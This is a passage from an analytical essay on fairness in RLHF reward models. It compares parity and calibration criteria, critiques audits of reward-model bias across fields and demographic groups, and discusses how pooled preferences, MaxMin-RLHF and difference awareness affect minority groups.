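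Mean-score parity is closer to the older meaning of the term. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the usual definition for a risk score, that the same share of each group scores above a cutoff, regardless of what its members later do. Probability parity depends on what the judges chose, so it requires equal predictive quality.

Choi and colleagues' second criterion, equalised odds, also departs from earlier usage. The term normally means comparing groups among cases with the same true outcome, such as defendants who did not reoffend. In a preference pair the true outcome is always that the judge chose $y_w$, so there is only one kind of case. Choi and colleagues condition on whether the reward model's own ranking was right:

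$$q_{g,k}=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\mid G=g,\;Y=k\big],\qquad Y=\begin{cases}1 & r(x,y_w)>r(x,y_l)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This criterion compares how confident the reward model is for each group when it is right and when it is wrong, but not how often it is right. Suppose that, for both groups, a reward model gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.8 when it ranks a pair correctly and 0.3 when it does not. It meets the criterion perfectly even if it ranks 90% of group A's pairs correctly and only 55% of group B's. Probability parity would detect the difference, because the average probability is 0.75 for group A and 0.575 for group B.

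The third version applies probability parity within each value of an attribute that may legitimately matter. In Choi and colleagues' example of an educational chatbot, advice may depend on a student's age but not on gender, so a developer compares boys and girls of the same age. Choi and colleagues call this counterfactual fairness, but it is a conditional form of parity. It differs from Kusner and colleagues' criterion because it compares different people instead of considering the same person with a different attribute.

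A stricter alternative to equal means is low mutual information between the score $R$ and the group:

$$I(R;G)=\sum_g P(g)\int p(r\mid g)\,\log\frac{p(r\mid g)}{p(r)}\,dr$$

Mutual information measures how much the score reveals about the group. It is zero only if the scores have the same distribution in every group. *Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models* proposes minimising it across groups that include categories of harm, such as the 19 in one safety dataset. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) gives a training objective for bias attributes in general. The objective rewards information about the judge's choice and subtracts information about the attribute, which is estimated with an extra output layer trained on the attribute. Like the penalty of Wang and colleagues, both proposals can miss a reward model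 that treats groups in opposite ways but gives them the same distribution of scores.

When the attribute appears in the answers, the two answers in a pair may belong to different groups. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) therefore separates accuracy on pairs from the same group from accuracy on pairs from different groups. A fixed bonus for stories about male surgeons cancels when both surgeons are men, so it doesn't affect same-group accuracy. In mixed pairs, the bonus raises accuracy when the better story has a male surgeon and lowers it when the better story has a female one. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (2019) requires equal accuracy for every combination of groups.

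| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Needs judges' choices | Prompt offset can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-score parity | Average score | No | Yes |
| Probability parity | Average probability given to the judge's choice | Yes | No |
| Equalised odds of Choi and colleagues | The same, separately for pairs ranked rightly and wrongly | Yes | No |
| Conditional parity | The same, within each value of a permitted attribute | Yes | No |
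| Zero mutual information | Whole distribution of scores | No | Yes |
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs ranked correctly | Yes | No |

*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward fairness" in yet another sense, which it distinguishes from social bias. It treats reward as a resource and training examples as its recipients, and it adds a measure of how evenly reward is distributed to the training objective. One such measure is Jain's index, $(\sum a_i)^2 / (n\sum a_i^2)$, where $a_i$ is the preferred answer's lead in pair $i$. The index equals 1 for leads of 2 and 2 and falls to 0.8 for leads of 3 and 1. The method is motivated partly by the fact that a rejected answer to one prompt can outscore a preferred answer to another, but that difference can be entirely due to an offset between prompts. Equal leads would also misrepresent the judges if they were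 nearly unanimous about one pair and split over another.

### Eight reward models and 16,000 abstracts

Song and colleagues tested mean-score parity on eight reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. They found no public collection of prompts with users' demographic details, so they used papers from arXiv, an online research archive, and treated eight fields as the groups: physics, mathematics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering, system science, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. They took 2,000 papers from each field, excluding any listed under more than one. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the answer was the real abstract. Because experts had written all the abstracts, the researchers assumed that quality was equal across fields and counted any difference in mean score as unfairness.

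Every model showed statistically significant differences between fields. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest field averages, divided by the model's overall average, and the F-statistic. The F-statistic compares variation between fields with variation within them, and would be about 1 if fields made no difference. The last column is calculated from the F-statistics and the sample size.

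| Reward model | RewardBench rank | Gap divided by mean | F-statistic | Variation in scores explained by field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1 | 12.49% | 428 | 16% |
| ArmoRM | 2 | 9.78% | 70 | 3% |
| GRM | 8 | 82.09% | 135 | 6% |
| FsfairX | 12 | −111.52% | 233 | 9% |
| Eurus | 16 | 39.53% | 156 | 6% |
| Tulu 2.5 | 19 | 262.89% | 385 | 14% |
| RM-Mistral | 22 | 110.63% | 270 | 11% |
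| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 23 | 87.46% | 518 | 18% |

In each model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly. Most models favoured the same fields. Field averages from five of the other seven models correlated with Nemotron's at 0.82 or more, but the correlation was −0.26 for ArmoRM and −0.74 for Eurus. Song and colleagues suggest that similar training data and methods may explain the agreement.

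The experiment shows that average scores vary with subject matter, but it is weak evidence of unfairness to people. Song and colleagues count occupation as a social group, but a research field is not a protected attribute like race or gender. The results do not show how the same models score questions from women or older users. Abstracts may also differ between fields in length and jargon, which reward models are known to use as shortcuts.

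The prompt offset is a bigger problem. Each title belongs to one field, so a difference between fields may consist entirely of offsets, which do not affect the trained model. A significance test can rule out chance but cannot distinguish an offset from a bias. One remedy would be to score each real abstract against a damaged version and compare across fields by how much, or how often, the real one scores higher.

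Dividing by the mean is also a problem because scores have no fixed zero. Suppose a model's field averages run from 1 to 2, with an overall mean of 1.5. The normalised gap is 67%. If the developer adds 10 to every score, the gap drops to 9%, and if the developer instead subtracts 2, it becomes −200%. Neither change affects the rankings or the trained model. The gap for FsfairX is negative because its average score is below zero.

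Song and colleagues conclude that better reward models are fairer, because the two models at the top of the leaderboard had the smallest normalised gaps. They acknowledge that Nemotron, the top model, had the second-largest differences by the F-statistic, which does not change when a constant is added to all scores. Among the other seven models, the F-statistic rises almost steadily as rank worsens. The conclusion remains a conjecture because it rests on eight models, one of which is a large exception.

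### When one group's judges agree less

Probability parity avoids the offset but can conflict with calibration. A reward is calibrated if its probabilities match what judges do, so that when it gives an answer a 70% chance, judges pick that answer 70% of the time. Suppose that on every pair 90% of the judges in group A would pick the same answer, while in group B only 65% would. The dataset records the choice of one judge per pair, taken at random. A perfectly calibrated reward gives the more popular answer a probability of 0.9 in group A. The recorded judge usually picks that answer, but in one case out of ten picks the other, to which the reward gave 0.1. The average probability for the recorded winner is therefore

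$$q_A=0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82,\qquad q_B=0.65^2+0.35^2=0.545$$

These are also the chances that two randomly chosen judges from the same group agree. Even a perfectly calibrated reward would therefore have assigned an average probability of only about 0.73 to the choices that InstructGPT's contractors made.

The gap of 0.275 violates probability parity, although the reward describes both groups exactly. A developer cannot close it by raising group B to 0.82, because even complete certainty about the more popular answer would raise group B only to 0.65. Group A therefore has to be lowered to 0.545, which means assigning a probability of only 0.556 to an answer that 90% of its judges prefer. That answer's lead in reward shrinks from 2.2 to 0.23, and the Bradley–Terry loss on group A's pairs rises from 0.33 to 0.61. At $\beta=1$, training on the original reward would multiply the odds of the popular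 answer by 9, while training on the equalised reward would multiply them by only 1.25. Group A's model would then barely reflect what nearly all its judges want, and group B would gain nothing.

Requiring equal ranking accuracy has a similar drawback. The best possible accuracy is 90% for group A and 65% for group B. To equalise them, the reward model would have to lower group A's accuracy to 65% by ranking the less popular answer first in 31% of group A's pairs.

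Whether group B has a complaint depends on why its judges agree less. If their tastes are more varied, no single score can please them all, and the problem is more one of representation than of prediction. If they had less time per pair or knew less about the subject, better data would help. The parity gap is the same in all these cases. A developer who collects several judgments per pair can estimate how well a calibrated reward would do for each group, then check how far the actual reward falls short.

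The minority groups in Zhao and colleagues' study could object on grounds of either calibration or parity. A reward model always assigns a probability above 50% to the answer it ranks first, so one that ranks only 31% of a group's pairs correctly is badly calibrated for that group as well as less accurate. Zhao and colleagues' method later ranked 74% of the same group's pairs correctly, so disagreement among the users cannot explain the original failure. Calibration and parity differ only when one group's choices are harder to predict even with the best model.

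Ordinary training pushes towards calibration. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) finds that a predictor with low error is often calibrated within groups without any special effort. The Bradley–Terry loss also favours calibration, since it is smallest when the reward's probabilities match how often judges actually prefer each response. Parity usually requires an extra constraint, and in the example the constraint makes the reward less accurate.

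### The impossibility results

A well-known dispute about criminal justice involved much the same conflict. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Defenders of the tool replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that both sides could not in general have what they wanted. They considered three conditions:

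- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.

All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group reoffends. They can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

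Chouldechova's derivation is shorter and applies to a yes-or-no rating. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, PPV the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. Then

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV were 65% and FNR 35% in both groups, the formula would give false positive rates of 36% and 22%. Equalising these rates would require changing PPV or FNR in at least one group.

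The theorem applies less directly to preference pairs. If a developer lists the two answers in random order and predicts whether the judge will pick the first, the correct prediction is "yes" half the time in every group. The base rates are then equal, which is one of the exceptions Kleinberg and colleagues allow. But they establish that exception by giving everyone the same score. For preference pairs, this would mean giving every answer an even chance, and the reward would contain no information.

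Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, describe a less drastic way to equalise errors while keeping calibration. The developer replaces a randomly chosen share of the predictions for the easier group with that group's base rate. In the example, the reward would assign an even chance to 86% of group A's pairs and keep its accurate probabilities on the rest, which lowers group A's average to 0.545. The reward would still be calibrated, because when answers are in random order and nothing else about them is available, an even chance is the right prediction. The developer can therefore reach parity without false probabilities if they are willing to discard most of the information about group A's preferences. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated method with equalised errors does better, and they expect most practitioners to object to this one,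 especially in health care and criminal justice.

Requiring equal ranking accuracy has the same result. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows which yes-or-no decisions a calibrated score can produce at a given cutoff. For preference pairs with a cutoff of one half, a calibrated score can produce a ranking roughly when that ranking is right more than half the time in each group. A ranking that is right 65% of the time in both groups meets this condition, but it is the one that reverses 31% of group A's pairs.

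The theorems do not show that parity is the wrong requirement. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation about which condition to relax. The argument for keeping a reward model calibrated is that the size of one response's lead over another determines how strongly training favors the higher-scoring response. Choi and colleagues want rewards to be both calibrated and fair, and they allow a tolerance because exact parity is often unattainable. The right tolerance depends on how much of the gap between groups comes from the judges.

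### Raising the worse-off group

Most people who object to unequal quality want the worse-served group to be served better, but strict equality can also be met by serving the other group worse. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* suggests a weaker requirement that avoids this problem, which is to make the lowest accuracy of any group as high as possible. In the example, making the reward worse for group A would not advance this objective, because it would not help group B.

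Zhao and colleagues look for Pareto improvements, changes that make at least one group better off and none worse off. They first train a specialised reward model for each preference group. They then train a single model to match both the judges' choices and the score gaps each specialist gives between responses in its group's pairs. The final model uses a user's identifier and past choices but does not need a group label.

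| Benchmark and method | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, ordinary training | 56.67% | 87.88% |
| Personal-LLM, extra weight on minority data | 73.33% | 90.12% |
| Personal-LLM, method of Zhao and colleagues | 75.00% | 91.06% |
| DSP, ordinary training | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| DSP, extra weight on minority data | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| DSP, method of Zhao and colleagues | 74.47% | 78.72% |

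Much of the original disparity was therefore avoidable with almost no loss to the majority. Simply giving the minority's data more weight achieved most of the gain, although the majority lost about two points on DSP. A gap of 16 points remained on Personal-LLM, so the improved reward would still fail a strict parity test. The Pareto standard also has a weakness as a definition of fairness, because a change that helps only the majority satisfies it.

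### Which questions count towards the average

A group's average accuracy depends on what its members ask about. Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly on programming and 70% on health, whoever is asking. If four-fifths of group A's questions are about programming and the rest are about health, and group B's proportions are reversed, accuracy is 86% for group A and 74% for group B. Someone who cares about how well the system serves each group will call this unfair, and word swaps miss this kind of harm. Someone who thinks health questions are just harder will compare the groups within each topic and find no gap. Under conditional parity, a developer can choose either answer by deciding whether topic is a permitted attribute.

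Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, make this a general objection. Fairness measures for lending or bail apply to a definite population, such as the defendants in one county. A general-purpose model serves many populations and tasks, and a reward that satisfies parity for one mix of users may violate it for another. They add that each context may involve different sensitive attributes, and that combining attributes multiplies the number of groups to test. Each of the 60 combinations of age, gender and race that Wang and colleagues used would need its own sample. With 100 pairs in a group, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so samples of that size could not reliably detect small gaps.

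The objection is a stronger argument against a single certificate of fairness for all uses than against measuring parity. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluations for specific contexts, and ask companies to share information about real prompts and usage so that outsiders can run these evaluations. A developer who knows who uses a medical assistant and what they ask it can at least check whether the reward predicts the choices of older and younger patients equally well.

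### Group labels

Parity tests need a group label for every example, and the developer must decide whether to label the user, the judge or a person in the text. Choi and colleagues allow labels from annotations, from classifiers, or from a language model that infers the attribute from the prompt, though wrong guesses mix the groups and can hide a gap. In the European Union, data protection law generally prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other special categories. The AI Act made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, which should include reward models. *Rewriting the rules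 of AI*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The processing must be strictly necessary, and developers may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must also secure the data, keep them from other parties, delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why they needed them. The article permits but does not require these checks outside the high-risk category. The list of special categories, which the Council of European Dentists (2026) reproduces, does not include sex, age or occupation, so developers can use those labels under the ordinary rules for personal data.

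## The case for counting every group's preferences

A developer who wants a reward to predict every group's choices equally well still has to decide whose choices to learn from. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant, and the chatbot trained on it leaves the grant out. Richer students benefit slightly, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

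This reward accurately summarises what the customers chose and contains no stereotype about poor students. The unfairness began when the developer pooled everyone's comparisons and fitted one score to them. That score favours the majority wherever a smaller group's preferences differ, so group membership predicts who gets a useful answer.

### How a majority's preference becomes everyone's answer

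Suppose 80% of judges prefer answer X to answer Y. The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the reward model gives X an 80% probability of being preferred, which requires X's reward to exceed Y's by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, the best-fitting single reward reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. The paper also proves a lower bound on how far the trained model falls short of what a group wants. The bound rises as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

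Training then magnifies the lead. If the starting model writes X and Y equally often, the trained model writes X 80% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 94% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.6% at $\beta = 0.25$. With no KL penalty it always writes X, and would do so even if the judges had split 51 to 49. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points this out and calls the extreme case preference collapse. The result also depends on the starting model. If it already writes X nine times as often as Y, the trained model writes X 97% of the time even at $\beta = 1$.

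Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which makes the optimum match the judges' split exactly. In tests on two language models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. But an exact match helps the minority only a little. Everyone gets X 80% of the time and Y 20% of the time, so members of the minority get the answer they prefer only one time in five.

An 80:20 split is unfair to a group when the same people lose on prompt after prompt and share a religion or an income level. If a different fifth of the judges lost on each prompt, the split would not be unfair to any group, because everyone would be in the majority about 80% of the time. Probability parity would detect the unfair case, because the reward gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other. But if the reward model has no information about who is asking, it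 can equalise these probabilities only by scoring X and Y the same, which leaves the starting model's odds unchanged for everyone.

Pooling also gives weak preferences the same weight as strong ones. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that pairwise comparisons record neither the strength of a preference nor the reasons for it. A rich student's mild boredom with grant information therefore counts as much as a poor student's need for it. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), many prominent projects also keep only the majority's verdict on each pair, so an 80:20 split enters the training data as if it were unanimous.

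However, a pooled reward does not always follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, it ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers X, Z, Y, and 40% rank them Z, Y, X. X scores 0.6, Z 0.7 and Y 0.2, so Z wins although most judges prefer X. Borda count often favours compromise answers like Z, but here X wins once the majority exceeds two-thirds.

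### What audits find for demographic groups

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, looked for these differences in nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models, rated the answers and described themselves. For each demographic group, they calculated how often each reward model ranked two answers the same way as the user. The table shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement, in percentage points.

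| Attribute | Smallest gap in any model | Largest gap in any model | Average gap | Models with a significant difference (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 11.6 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 | 4 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 8 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 9 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 2 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 8 of 9 |
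| Employment | 1.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 8 of 9 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 7 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 4 of 9 |

The religion gaps are the largest but the least reliable. The gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to grow with the number of groups and with the noise in small ones, and the sample included only three Sikhs, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions. The significance tests also count answer pairs rather than people, and each person supplied many pairs, so the tests probably overstate the certainty. The evidence for location is firmer, because the smallest region compared had 43 users and the gap exceeded 5 points in eight of the nine models.

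Even so, these gaps are much smaller than the 31 and 48 points that Zhao and colleagues found between groups defined by taste. Li and colleagues suggest that developers recruit judges unevenly across the world. This is plausible but hard to verify, because developers rarely document who their judges were. Some groups may also have asked harder questions or agreed less among themselves.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares reward models with opinion surveys. Elle gave seven reward models multiple-choice questions, scored every option, and converted the scores into percentages. For example, if "agree" scores 1.39 higher than "disagree", the result is 80% agreement. The measure of fit runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when these percentages match a group's actual answers.

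On PRISM, the fit with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 and depended more on the reward model than on the group. But on 493 questions from American surveys, the models tended to fit the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Agreement between models was strongest for income groups (0.91) and much weaker for ethnic groups (0.3). The models best fit people from the American South and people with less formal education, and fit some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well. Telling the reward model which group to answer for barely improved the fit.

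These results do not suggest that reward models simply favour the privileged, and they may partly reflect the method. A reward model that scores all answers nearly the same will come out close to an even split on every question, so it will match groups whose members disagree among themselves. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may differ.

### Making the reward indifferent between groups

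Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer controversial questions in up to 50 words as a member of each group. In the results they highlight, the answers written as a non-religious person scored −6.33 on average, against −7.08 for a Muslim and −7.23 for a Buddhist. Prompt offsets cannot explain these differences because GPT-4o answered the same questions for every group. But GPT-4o's answers as a Buddhist, for example, may differ from what Buddhists would write.

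Their repair method, Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM), uses pairs of such answers that the original reward model scores very differently. It minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2))^2\big]+\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are two groups' answers to question $x$, $\theta$ denotes the reward model's parameters, $\theta_0$ denotes their original values, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the two answers' scores together, and the second keeps the reward model close to its original state.

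FaRM reduced the average agreement gap across the nine attributes from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in another. But scores on the four parts of RewardBench fell substantially, by 3.0 to 5.6 points for the first model and 5.2 to 11.0 for the second.

The loss contains no preference pairs, so only the second term preserves what the reward model has learned about good answers. Without that term, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the best solution is to give every answer the same score. Part of the smaller gap may therefore come from a reward that distinguishes less between answers. They report that agreement improved for previously under-served groups, which weaker distinctions alone would not explain. But FaRM trains the reward not to favor any group's opinions, and someone who wants every group's preferences to count may want the reward to learn what each group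 prefers.

### Serving the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues learn a separate reward for each group, then train one language model for whichever group is doing worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, does not need demographic labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each judge to the one that best predicts that judge's choices, retrains each reward model on its own judges, and repeats. During training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward at each step and updates the language model to raise it.

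They tested the method on users simulated by GPT-4, in two groups with opposing tastes in style. The table shows how often a pooled reward model ranked each group's pairs correctly as one group came to outnumber the other. It also shows how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's when GPT-4 judged them by each group's preferences.

| Training | Reward accuracy, larger group | Reward accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
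|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

When one group was larger than the other, training on their pooled preferences produced answers that the smaller group liked less than the untrained model's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the smaller group preferred the trained model's answers, and the larger group's win rate did not visibly drop. The win rates come from only 50 prompts, so each has a margin of error of about 14 points, but two other pairs of simulated groups showed the same pattern.

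In another experiment, 80% of simulated judges wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them short. Pooled training produced long positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones, which satisfied both groups. Some conflicts have no answer that satisfies both groups. If one group wants X, the other wants Y equally strongly, and the two are incompatible, the max-min solution is to write each half the time, even if one group has 99% of the users. With an 80:20 split, this reduces the share of users who get their preferred answer to 50%, compared with 80% if the model always writes X. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a broader family of rules that maximise total welfare subject to limits on harm to any individual or group. Max-min is a special case, and a developer could choose a milder limit.

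Identifying the worst-served group is also difficult because each group's reward has its own undetermined offset, which can change which group appears worst off. Measuring each group's gain over the starting model would remove the offset, although the groups' scales might still differ. The method cannot work with only one comparison per judge because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, such data look the same whether everyone is indifferent or half the judges strongly favour each answer. Two comparisons per judge can be enough under mild assumptions. *MPO* (2025) also describes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable in training and resource-intensive because it needs several reward models.

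Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, also separate the groups' rewards but do not recombine them. Their preference-aware RLHF sorts judges into three clusters and scores answers with the reward for the relevant cluster. They simulated 60 judges, with 20 each preferring concise, detailed and technical answers. Compared with a pooled reward, their method raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

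The pooled reward did worse than a coin toss because the groups' preferences conflicted. The gain in accuracy is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller gap could be, since the test data contained only about 80 comparisons per group. The group for which the pooled reward was most accurate became the group with the lowest accuracy, at 63.5%, even though its accuracy had risen by 7 points. The paper calls this group the majority, but all three groups had the same number of judges. The rewards were simple logistic regressions, and no language model was trained on them.

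Better data may be a cheaper remedy. Developers increasingly use AI models to simulate human judges, and the simulations are less accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) prioritised human labelling for one designated group and for people whom the simulations represented poorly. Human labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels.

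### When a group's preferences are prejudiced

Suppose a fifth of the judges, all from one community, mark down any shortlist that includes candidates with foreign names. Pooling all the judges' ratings would let the others outvote them. A max-min objective could give their view as much weight as everyone else's, and a separate reward for their group would give its members a hiring assistant that discriminates. The harmed candidates are neither users nor judges, so fairness to the judges conflicts with fairness to the people described in the answers.

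Defenders of group representation can reply that pooling protects the candidates only when the prejudiced judges are outnumbered. If four-fifths of the judges shared the prejudice, a pooled reward would adopt it and training would magnify it. Max-min would at least give weight to judges from the group described, if there were any.

They could also count only what judges want for themselves, not what judges want done to others. For example, they would count a wish for brief answers but not a wish for shortlists without foreign names. This is hard to do with ordinary preference pairs because, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* notes, judges cannot say whether a choice expresses their own taste or their view of the public good.

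The better reply is to limit what any group's preferences can do to other people, as the harm limits in *Algorithmic Impact* allow. A developer could forbid any bonus or penalty for names, in line with counterfactual invariance, and let the groups' preferences determine tone, length and emphasis. This handles clear cases such as the shortlist, but leaves open who sets the limits when groups disagree about what counts as prejudice, for example over religious teaching on the roles of men and women.

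*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses mainstream opinion to limit how much a group's preferences count. When training a reward model for one country, its method gives less weight to choices that a general reward model scores well below the rejected answer. At the default setting, a choice keeps only 14% of its normal weight if the rejected answer scores 2 points higher. This is meant to avoid entrenching harmful content "under the guise of representativeness". But the weight depends on the difference in scores, not on harm, so the method could also suppress the poorer students' preference for information about the Pell Grant.

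Developers can consult the public without building its prejudices into a model. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports on Collective Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on principles drawn from public deliberation. The resulting model showed lower bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks. However, people may endorse fairer principles in a discussion than they apply when choosing between two answers.

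### When a group's average misdescribes its members

Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men prefer cautious financial advice, and the rest prefer bold advice. If a developer tailors the reward to gender, the model will give cautious advice to women and bold advice to men. With equal numbers of women and men, this satisfies 60% of users, compared with 50% if everyone gets the same advice. The other 40% get advice they don't want because their preference differs from that of most people in their group. A woman and a man who both want bold advice will also get different answers, which violates counterfactual invariance.

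Results from Oh and colleagues suggest that group averages can add little to a reward model's accuracy. They trained reward models for seven countries on PRISM. When they started from a small, older reward model, their method raised average accuracy from 58.6% to 63.4%, but training on each country's data alone reached 62.1%. When they started from the larger and newer Tülu 3 reward model, their best version raised accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.0%. They also warn that national averages can hide the views of minorities within a country.

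Grouping judges by their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, avoids assuming that people of one religion or country think alike. But a protected group, such as a small religious minority, may still be poorly served if it ends up in a cluster dominated by others, and developers would need demographic labels to check for this. They could instead learn a reward for each user from a few choices, but Halpern and colleagues note that this may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

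When groups' preferences conflict, a single answer can sometimes include what several groups want, so the model doesn't need to tailor it. The college chatbot could briefly mention the Pell Grant to every student who asks about costs. This would give poorer students the information they need and take richer students a few seconds to read, and the developer would not have to guess anyone's income.

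## The case for letting the reward use the attribute when it matters

Some correct answers depend on a protected attribute. A model can mention the Pell Grant to every student, but it should give different lists to a user who asks for notable women film-makers and one who asks for notable men. The United States draft applied only to men, and some medical risks differ between the sexes. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term difference awareness for the ability to recognise such cases. The paper mentions that Google's Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch when asked for actors to play the last emperor of China without relying on stereotypes.

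A reward that is blind to the attribute cannot learn these answers. Let $d$ be the score of a list of women film-makers minus the score of a list of men, and suppose blindness forces $d$ to be the same whichever list the user requests. If judges always choose the list the user asked for, the average Bradley–Terry loss over the two requests is

$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-d})+\tfrac12\log(1+e^{d})$$

The loss is smallest at $d=0$, where it equals 0.69, the same as for guessing. Any other value of $d$ ranks the lists correctly for one request and wrongly for the other. A reward that can use the attribute can bring the loss close to zero.

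Few people defend blindness this strict, since counterfactual invariance is meant only for tasks that do not depend on the attribute. A developer can build that limit into the requirement:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=r(x',y_1)-r(x',y_2)\quad\text{for every pair }(x,x')\in\mathcal{I}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of counterfactual pairs in which the attribute should make no difference. Outside $\mathcal{I}$, the reward may rank answers differently for different groups. The hard part is deciding which pairs belong in $\mathcal{I}$.

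### Measuring difference awareness

Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 took equal treatment as the ideal. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each to test whether models can tell when groups should be treated differently. The right answer singles out a group in half of each set and treats the groups alike in the other half.

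Four sets are descriptive, meaning that the answers depend only on facts. They cover religion by country, representation in occupations, American discrimination law and asylum. One question is whether Catholics or Protestants could more reasonably have claimed asylum from persecution in Mexico in 2014 (the answer is Protestants). The other four sets are normative, so the answers also depend on values. The benchmark's correct answer to one question is that a white American, but not a Lakota tribal member, should avoid wearing a war bonnet in a costume contest with a cash prize. Another set is about whether employers should try harder to recruit Black Americans or white Americans into particular occupations.

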